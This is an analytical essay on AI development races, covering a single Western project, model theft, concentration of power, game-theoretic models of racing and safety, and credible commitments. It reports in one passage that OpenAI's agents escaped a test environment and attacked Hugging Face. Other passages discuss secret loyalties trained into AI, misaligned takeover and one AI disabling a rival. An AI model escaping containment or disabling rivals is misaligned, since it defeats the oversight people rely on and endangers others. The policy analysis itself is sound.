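Forethought expects a single project to reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. A merger would also end any race to the top on safety among the Western companies.

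A merger could even speed up development, because it pools computing power. Suppose three developers each have 100 units of computing power and use half of it for capability research, much of it on the same problems. If they merge and cut the research share to 20%, the merged project still puts 60 of its 300 units into one effort, compared with 50 in each effort before. The share would have to fall below about 17% before that effort received less computing power than each developer's did.

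That calculation assumes that the merged project uses its computing power as well as the separate companies did. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter predicted that merging would slow progress enormously, arguing that many groups worked on nuclear fusion in the 1960s and that progress became very slow after the field centralised. Another commenter replied that fusion needed better magnets and materials, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the effect of a merger, since almost nobody in the West was working on an atomic bomb before it began.

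A faster American project could reduce racing with China. Suppose an American company would build human-level AI in month 24 and China would do so in month 30. The company could pause for up to six months at the most dangerous stage and still be ahead. If pooling American projects brings the American date forward to month 18, the pause can last up to a year. The extra six months would be especially useful because safety researchers could study the dangerous system itself. But if China merges its own projects in response and also gains six months, the American lead shrinks back to six months and both countries build human-level AI six months sooner.

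Forethought thinks China would probably respond this way, so the race between the two countries would intensify. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or to Chinese attempts to slow it down, such as a blockade of Taiwan. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop and wait, however large its lead. Forethought admits it could be wrong about this, for instance if China lacks the computing power to keep up.

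### Protecting the models from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the model without paying to train it. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into, and it would have more money to spend on each and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so attackers would probably try harder and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would.

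One commenter objected that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Merging them would therefore reduce the risk unless the merged company attracted enough extra attacks to nearly triple its chance of a theft. Forethought answers this kind of worry by saying that the American government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

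Forethought also expects a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive. Another commenter thought Forethought should compare merged and separate projects when each reaches a given capability, not on the same calendar date. If a merged project develops AI faster, it will have to protect a dangerous model sooner, with less time to prepare.

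### Power in few hands

Forethought's biggest worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Companies competing for customers have to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president has more time for one project than for five. At the extreme, a small group could use the project's AI to seize power permanently.

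Rivals also provide an outside check. Someone inside a project might train its AI to have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. Competing developers would have the expertise to discover this and a reason to expose it. With only one project, far fewer people outside it would know what to look for.

OpenAI's security failure in July 2026 shows how useful outsiders can be. The company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. But Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer, and skilled, independent outsiders like it could exist even if there were only one frontier project.

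Government control doesn't guarantee public oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and they were told very little. Even Harry Truman, the vice president, didn't learn about it until he became president.

A well-designed project could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, requiring it to publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and banning it from lobbying. But a government could later abandon these rules, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its constraints once it was powerful enough.

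Bostrom's answer is to spread ownership around the world. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, and that a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would be more unequal, at about 0.96. This is a good argument about who gets the profits, but a company whose AI was powerful enough to overthrow a government could presumably ignore its shareholders too.

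### Forethought's verdict and the replies

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and thinks that how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are.

It also rejects the argument that, because a single project is inevitable, people should concentrate on designing a good one. Rising costs will push some developers out, but more than one could remain. If training costs each company $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government worried about national security could also contract with several companies, as it does in defence.

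The best reply is that Forethought's conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) below 10%, and says many people's estimates are higher. If AI takes over, it hardly matters how people would have divided power among themselves.

Whether one project is safer than several can depend on how much racing raises the risk of AI takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single project carries a 5% risk of takeover and a 10% risk of permanent dictatorship, while several projects carry risks of 8% and 3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, several projects are safer, with a total risk of 11% compared with 15%. But if racing raises their takeover risk to 20%, their total risk is 23%, and a single project is safer.

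Other commenters doubted that a government would run a single project well. If it chose a careless leader, nobody else would be in a position to do better. That supports Forethought's conclusion, but for a different reason.

Other arrangements fall between one project and many. A central project could train the basic models and test them for catastrophic risks, then let five or more companies turn them into products. That would remove the race to train the largest model while keeping some competition for customers. Or a coalition could build several systems at the same pace in separate data centres. Both would spread power more widely than a single project that did everything, though whoever controlled the central project or the coalition would still have a great deal of it.

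### One system or several

A single project could also be a single point of failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, imagine that every superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those might be able to protect humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, but acknowledge that people could die in a long conflict between the systems.

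One of Forethought's commenters drew the opposite conclusion from similar reasoning. Each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system, and if one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, there should be as few projects as possible. The table shows how the chance of a good outcome depends on how many of three systems must be aligned, assuming each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

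| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Three, if all must be aligned | Three, if two are enough | Three, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |

Three systems are better than one if a single aligned system can protect humanity from the other two, and worse if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe. If it takes two systems to do either, three are better only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. More systems also help less if developers train them in similar ways, because they may then have the same faults. A single project could also build several different systems, so fewer developers doesn't necessarily mean fewer systems.

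A merger might also make it easier for one AI to dominate. In a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI tries to disable the second, and succeeds if it can complete its attack before the second has arrived and prepared a defence. For example, if an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes three, a second AI that arrives 15 days after the first is ready in time, but one that arrives 60 days after isn't. More developers usually mean shorter gaps between them. So a merged project could spend its long lead on safety, but its AI would have no rival during that time.

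### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Developers could also reduce their number late in the race without a government forcing them to merge. In its charter, first published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting another project if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

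In the same passage, OpenAI says it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. The promise would remove one competitor when racing is most dangerous. But it wouldn't help if the leading project were careless, because OpenAI would then keep competing. The promise could also speed up the leading project, since OpenAI would be helping it.

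There is no public record of OpenAI invoking its charter's promise to help a rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for that help. But the charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to decide that a rival doesn't qualify.

The promise remained in place after OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter, which sets out the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this as a renewed commitment, but points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

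OpenAI's more recent statements are vaguer. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) left out the promise to stop competing and wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the original promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

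### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader could also persuade a rival to drop out by sharing some of what it discovers. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models this as a game between two countries, one of which starts ahead.

In each period, a country can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Smaller discoveries are useful too. A country gets the full value of a discovery if only it has it, and half if both do.

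The countries can avoid a race with the following deal:

1. The laggard stops doing research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing or to whatever they would have done without it.

The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of discoveries without paying for research. The leader loses half the value of each discovery it shares. In return, it is certain to win, and the laggard's research no longer causes accidents. The leader also has a reason to keep its word, because the gap doesn't grow and the laggard could start racing again with as good a chance as before.

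Paying the laggard to stay out can fail because it lacks this protection. While the laggard stays out, the leader pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before that point. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even earlier, so they never reach a deal. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work and sharing doesn't, so neither method is always better.

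When small discoveries aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out, with or without a deal. When they are worth more and the stakes are high, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value, the leader won't share at any gap, because it is no longer worried enough about a race.

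*The IAEA Solution* also shows that the deal can sometimes hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager first let the laggard do research in secret. The laggard may still choose not to, because research costs money, an accident would reveal the secret work, and it already gets the leader's discoveries for free. This works best when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or damaging. Stafford and Trager then hide the leader's discoveries from the laggard instead. The leader has to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one, and the deal ends if it misses a delivery. An honest leader can miss one if bad luck stalls its research and it has nothing left that the laggard doesn't know. Each test hides only one side's behaviour, so the results don't show that a deal would hold if neither side could see what the other was doing.

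The real-world parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of weapons technology. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, demanded something in return, so negotiators added guaranteed access to civilian technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, and some studies have found that receiving civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb. Sharing technology can give a laggard some of the knowledge it would need to break the deal.

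A deal between AI companies would be harder than the two-country model suggests. With three developers, the leader would have to satisfy two laggards, either of which could restart the race. Paying a competitor to stay out of a market could also break competition law. And the leader would have to judge how much to share. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds in a related model that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing too much with such a rival could therefore give it a reason to take the risk.

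## Which newcomers change the race

The N versus N+1 argument counts developers, but some newcomers surely matter more than others. Founders have started dozens of neolabs in the past few years, and it's unlikely that each hurried the leaders as much as OpenAI hurried Google. If the harm depends on the number of developers, every founding near the frontier does harm, but if it depends on the newcomer's position, most foundings are nearly harmless and a few do a lot of damage. We can't use most of the models so far to decide between these views, because they assume that a newcomer is much like every other developer.

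### How far behind the newcomer is

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

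A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules reward a small lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, and one player always chooses Safe. A rival that also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A rival that chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and, with a 10% chance of a setback, averages about 99 points. A rival that always chooses Unsafe averages only 12.

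From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they raced.

The rival's last move mattered more. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to 65%.

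The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, which would turn an even chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly lower when they were further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove one move caused the next.

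If AI companies behave like these players, a newcomer in last place does the most harm when it catches up by cutting safety and its rivals can see it doing so. A newcomer that keeps its precautions and stays behind gives its rivals less reason to react, although it will be tempted to drop those precautions.

When both players had just chosen Safe, players with a two-step lead had 45% lower odds of choosing Unsafe than players who were level. A leader would lose that extra caution if a newcomer caught up, which is roughly what Hoffman feared would happen to DeepMind.

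Every race in the experiment had two players, so it can't show what effect a third would have. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### How close the developers are now

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many test results into one measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

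Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. That count may overstate how often one company overtakes another, because some changes may be a company replacing its own model. Even so, a developer that stopped for three months to study a worrying system could expect another model to overtake its own before it finished.

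Third place isn't settled either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta, not Google DeepMind, third.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The gap depends on the test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case four months would be seven or eight.

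Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. So a developer can stay within months of the frontier for years without reaching it.

A lag of a few months could also matter much more later than it does now. In Gan's model, three racing developers take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automated engineering to superhuman science, and about three months to cover the second half. A rival four months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. If progress accelerates like that, newcomers that look close today may fall too far behind to compete, even if they don't slow down.

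### What rivals know about each other

A newcomer's real distance from the front affects its rivals only if they know or guess it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, learning about rivals' capabilities could make a race either safer or more dangerous, but that model doesn't include luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that it matters a lot.

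Two states compete in their model. As in the Armstrong model, each state's performance, k, is its capability minus the safety level it chooses. The first state wins with probability

e^(m k₁)/(e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)).

Decisiveness, m, measures how much a performance lead affects who wins. If m is 0, the winner is random. With a performance lead of 0.5, the leading state wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. As m approaches infinity, the leading state becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assume. The rest of the model is the same as theirs, with enmity written as η and a rival's success worth 1 − η.

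If the two states are equally capable and both know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(ηm), capped at 1, which means full precautions. At an enmity (η) of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 63% when m is 6 and 78% when m is 10. Close rivals are therefore harmless in this model as long as luck mostly decides who wins.

Now suppose that one state is ahead by a known amount, Δ, and that the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level follows in three steps:

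1. The leader can afford more safety than the laggard, up to a difference of Δ, and still win.
2. The laggard can cut its own safety to get ahead, but only down to a point. If the leader wins with a safety level of s, that is worth (1 − η)s to the laggard. Winning with a safety level lower than (1 − η)s would be worse for the laggard than losing.
3. The leader therefore raises s until the laggard could overtake it only by going below that point. This happens when s − Δ = (1 − η)s, so s = Δ/η.

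At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes full precautions. If a rival closes half the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 50%, and if the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance rises to 90%. In this model, a newcomer that catches up can greatly raise the chance of disaster even if it is no more reckless than the leader's previous rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. When capabilities are private, each state knows only its own, so a weak state suspects that it is behind and takes risks to make up for it. When capabilities are public, a state far behind can see that cutting corners won't help much, and one far ahead can see that it has time to be careful. But two close rivals can also see that they are close, which gives them more reason to cut corners.

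Whether public knowledge calms the race depends on how common and how dangerous those close contests are. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for illustration, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If a small lead settles the race, private knowledge is most dangerous when both states are weak, because otherwise the stronger and more careful state wins. Two states are more likely to be close in strength than to both be weak, so public knowledge does more harm in this case. If luck matters more, close rivals have less reason to cut safety, and public knowledge makes the race safer overall.

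In a third case, the states don't even know their own capabilities. This is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low while nobody knows how to build a technology and to rise as the method becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and the American project then put more weight on speed and less on safety.

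The evidence on m in AI is mixed. Scaling laws let developers predict how much they will gain from a bigger model, which suggests that m is high. But the lead has changed 17 times without settling the race, so a small lead on today's tests isn't decisive. That could change quickly if the first developer to automate AI research can pull away from the others.

The two historical examples don't show whether private or public information is worse, because the United States sped up in both cases. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame private information for this race, and think it might not have happened if the Soviet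 leaders had been able to back up their claims. They blame public information for the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later.

The model covers two states and does not let new competitors join, so applying it to newcomers takes some guesswork. It suggests that a newcomer far behind does the least harm if everyone can see that it is far behind. But many founders have an incentive to seem close to the front, because investors prefer to back companies that do. Most neolabs have released nothing commercial, so their rivals have to guess how advanced they are. A newcomer nearly level with the leaders might do less harm by keeping its progress secret, at least when a small lead is enough to win, though secrecy also makes an agreement to slow down harder to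 keep.

In one extension of the model, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against another careful one, so a careless newcomer makes careful developers less careful. In a second extension, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. If winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each state chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster (unless it was already taking full precautions). This is because each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit. Even a newcomer with little chance of winning can therefore make this kind of race more dangerous.

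### Who competes with whom

In most models of the AI race, every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates up to about a thousand developers, each racing only against its own contacts. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy contacts who are doing better and don't plan ahead.

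Each developer in the simulation is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, two simple comparisons describe the problem:

- Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish s times sooner, so each earns (1 − p)s times as much per round. Everyone is better off being safe if (1 − p)s is less than 1.
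- An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If half the population is unsafe, unsafe developers earn more on average, and so spread, as long as 3(1 − p)s is more than 1.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and p is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off without it.

This dilemma can be less severe depending on which developers race each other. When Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers on a grid, each racing four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone raced everyone. But unsafe development became much less common when a few developers, called hubs, had many more contacts than the rest. This is probably because a hub's contacts copy it when it succeeds. An unsafe hub soon faces unsafe rivals and earns less, while a safe hub ends up among safe rivals and does well.

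Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. When the prize was close, safety rose sharply as the hubs became safe and then levelled off. When the prize was far away, income along the way mattered more, and making just the largest hub (0.1% of the population) permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even when the danger was so low that everyone would have been better off moving faster.

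Whether this result is good news for a careful newcomer depends partly on how the simulation counts success. The simulation adds up a hub's earnings from all its contacts. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided those earnings by the number of contacts, most of the benefit of uneven connections disappeared. Also, three frontier developers that all compete with each other have no hub among them. The result might apply to the wider industry, where some companies compete in many markets and others in one, but a newly founded company is unlikely to be the best connected.

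Real developers also respond to each other, which these ones can't. Fernández Domingos and Han analyse their own race with an evolutionary model that includes copycats, players who open with either Safe or Unsafe and then repeat their rival's last choice. When players are assumed to strongly favour the strategy with the highest payoff, the most common type always chooses Unsafe if the maximum setback risk is 10%. At 60%, the most common type is the copycat that opens with Unsafe, and at 90% it is the copycat that opens with Safe.

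A newcomer that always chooses Safe will make any copycat choose Safe from the second round on. But if the copycat opened with Unsafe, it keeps its half-step lead and wins. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, the copycat can expect about 103 points and the newcomer gets 8.6. A company that did this would make its rival safer but probably go out of business, so it might still be worth founding, though not as an investment.

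### Publishing everything

OpenAI's founders originally planned to share much of their work, and a newcomer today could argue that openness removes the reason to race. Gan shows that it would if every developer published every capability finding immediately, because they would then all be working at one shared frontier.

Suppose there are three developers and one of them raises its research by three percentage points. The average rises by one point, and powerful AI arrives slightly sooner for all three. The developer gets no closer to winning the prize, since its rivals reach powerful AI at the same moment. It gains a little from receiving its own payoff earlier, but it has to count all of the danger its research adds, because the developers now share one frontier and none can ignore part of the danger.

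The racing hurdle then falls from 8.3% a month to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6% with full publication, compared with 12% if the prize no longer rewarded speed but each developer still had its own frontier. The hurdle no longer depends on the number of developers, so in this version a fourth developer that published everything wouldn't make the others race harder.

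Publishing works only if everyone does it, because a newcomer that publishes alone gives its findings to rivals who keep theirs secret. Gan also lists three ways real releases fall short of the ideal.

Developers publish late, and the head start this gives them restores part of the reward for speed. With Gan's figures, a developer that published everything four months late would have 35% better odds of winning the prize than a rival that depended on its findings. A seven-month delay would raise that to 69%.

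They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry. An open-weight release lets anyone run the model, but it is far from full publication because the developer doesn't have to reveal how it trained the model or what it is working on next.

Finally, Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic developers publish. A Chinese developer seven months behind could use American findings to catch up while keeping its own work secret, and the American developers would again be in a race. Sharing findings only among domestic developers would avoid this if the findings didn't leak, but that seems optimistic once several companies and all their staff have them.

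Partial openness could therefore be worse than secrecy, because it brings rivals closer together while still rewarding whoever gets ahead. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals make the race more dangerous when a small lead decides it. Gan's result also covers only the risk of developers losing control of their own systems, not the risk of outsiders misusing what developers publish.

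### The newcomers most likely to matter

The table lists these conditions, starting with the most harmful. The order is only rough because the effects are judgements based on models and one small experiment.

| Newcomer | Likely effect on the others | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly level with the leader when a small lead decides the race | The leader gives up precautions to stay ahead | Luck still plays a large part in who wins |
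| Catches up by openly cutting safety | Rivals copy it | Rivals are sure it will fail anyway |
| Publishes some of its findings, or publishes late | Laggards catch up and still have a reason to race | Everyone publishes everything at once |
| Far behind, but rivals think it is close | Rivals hurry for no reason | Good evidence of what it can really do |
| Far behind, and rivals know it | Very little | It catches up, or its own tests can cause a disaster |
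| Careful, successful and connected to many other developers | Some rivals become safer | It loses too much ground to stay in business |

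## How credible commitments change the answer

Most of the models described so far assume that developers can't make binding promises, so each picks its speed knowing that its rivals can change theirs. If developers could bind themselves, adding another might matter less, because a newcomer that is certain to hold back poses little threat. But a newcomer that refuses to sign could also make the addition matter more, by ruining an agreement that would otherwise have worked.

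### What makes a promise credible

A developer may well be sincere when it promises to slow down, but it might not keep that promise later, when a breakthrough gives it a chance to take the lead. Others have reason to believe the promise only if breaking it would harm the developer, be easy to see, or be impossible.

Suppose two developers each leave a deposit with a trustee and forfeit it if they speed up. In the two-player dilemma described at the start, each got 60 when both held back, and one that sped up alone got 74. A deposit worth 20 cuts the 74 to 54, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to speed up, it will still speed up, because it gets 30 (50 − 20) by speeding up and only 26 by holding back. Holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the deposit is worth more than 24. A company worth close to a trillion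 dollars would need to deposit far more than a token sum.

A developer could also make a commitment credible by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company and report every large training run within days. The evaluator wouldn't punish the developer for breaking the commitment, but the developer knows its rivals would find out and respond before it had gained much.

A developer can also take a step it can't undo. If it has promised not to use a breakthrough to get ahead, it can publish the breakthrough, and later managers can't make it secret again. Few steps towards a slower pace are as final, since a company that closes a data centre, for example, can rent another.

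### How rivals respond to one developer's pledge

UChicago Harris reports a hopeful result from the fixed-pool model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, even though they remain free not to, and every company can end up better off. In their abstract, the economists make a slightly weaker claim, that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

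Gan finds that rivals may slow down, ignore the pledge or speed up. When one developer slows slightly, each rival becomes slightly more likely to win the prize, and this changes how much the rival gains by arriving a month earlier:

1. If p is the rival's chance of winning, an extra month's lead raises it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For a rival with less than an even chance, speed becomes more effective as p rises. That is a reason to hurry.
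2. A rival with a better chance of winning also expects more from the future and has more to lose in a catastrophe. Any further improvement in its odds is a smaller addition to what it already expects. That is a reason to slow down.

With P again as the prize and B as what a losing developer keeps, the gain from speed, as a share of what the rival expects, is proportional to Pp(1 − p)/(B + Pp). It falls as p rises if Pp² is greater than B(1 − 2p). When N developers are about level, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

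P/B > N(N − 2).

Rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to the value kept without it is above this number, and speed up if it is below.

| Developers | Rivals slow down if P/B is above | What rivals do when P/B is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Slow down, so they match the pledge |
| 3 | 3 | Nothing, so they ignore it |
| 4 | 8 | Speed up, so they exploit it |
| 5 | 15 | Speed up, so they exploit it |

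At a ratio of 3, which Gan uses, a developer gains most from speed when its chance of winning is one third. Arriving a month sooner then raises its expected payoff by 2.5%, compared with 2.25% at a chance of one half and 2.4% at one quarter. If one of two evenly matched developers makes a pledge, the rival's chance rises above one half, where it gains less from speed, so it eases off. With three evenly matched developers, each already has a one-third chance, so a small pledge has no effect. With four, a pledge raises each rival's chance from one quarter towards one third, which gives all three more reason to hurry.

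A fourth developer could therefore undermine another developer's pledge without breaking any promise or refusing to sign anything. The effect is small, though, and in Gan's main scenario four developers already put as much as they can into research, so they have no room to speed up. The effect also depends on the size of the prize. If P/B were 10, rivals would match a small pledge in a race of two, three or four developers and exploit it only in a race of five. A large prize makes developers race harder, but it also makes them more likely to follow when one of them stops.

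The same condition determines when a pledge benefits the developer that makes it. Going slightly slower than its preferred speed loses a developer almost nothing, so a small pledge to slow down leaves it better off if rivals slow down at all in response. With two developers, even one that cared only about its own payoff would gain by committing to go slower. With four developers, a ratio of 3 and room to speed up, such a developer would gain by committing to go faster.

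The two papers probably differ because they make different assumptions about what a rival can do once the pressure on it eases. Gan holds safety effort fixed, and one developer's restraint doesn't change how much danger another's speed adds, so a pledge affects rivals only through the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let companies move resources between speed and safety. When a competitor slows down, a company can presumably spend more on safety without falling behind. It also becomes more likely to build the dangerous system itself, which gives it more reason to make that system safe. Real developers can change their safety effort, so Gan's condition may understate how much small pledges help. But nothing forces a company to spend more on safety when a competitor slows down, and its investors might prefer that it didn't.

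### One developer's pledge or a rule for all

A large pledge can slow rivals down even where a small one has no effect. If one of Gan's three developers almost stops, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to nearly one half, well past the peak. The table shows what happens when one developer commits to using a given share of its computing power for capability research, and when a common rule holds all three to that share. Without restraint, all three use 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

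| Research share | Rivals' research share if only one developer slows | Catastrophe, one developer | Catastrophe, common rule | Part of the rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, most of the 18-point improvement comes from the developer that slows down, because it no longer adds much danger. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%. Their response accounts for the other four points.

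The pledge also hurts the developer that makes it. By Gan's formulas, that developer would arrive in month 69 and its rivals in month 20, which leaves it with about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk, while each rival's roughly doubles. A rule that bound all three would more than triple each developer's payoff. So a developer can want a rule that binds everybody while refusing to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point to UChicago Harris, saying that AI companies that call for regulation may do so because common limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

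Even if a common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best version would bring the probability of catastrophe down to 47%, ten points lower than when one developer practically withdraws under its own pledge.

Three separate promises to obey the rule wouldn't be enough. At the slow pace the rule requires, another month of delay is worth far less than the racing hurdle, so each developer would gain by speeding up again. It would gain most if the others kept their promises.

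### Restraint without a contract

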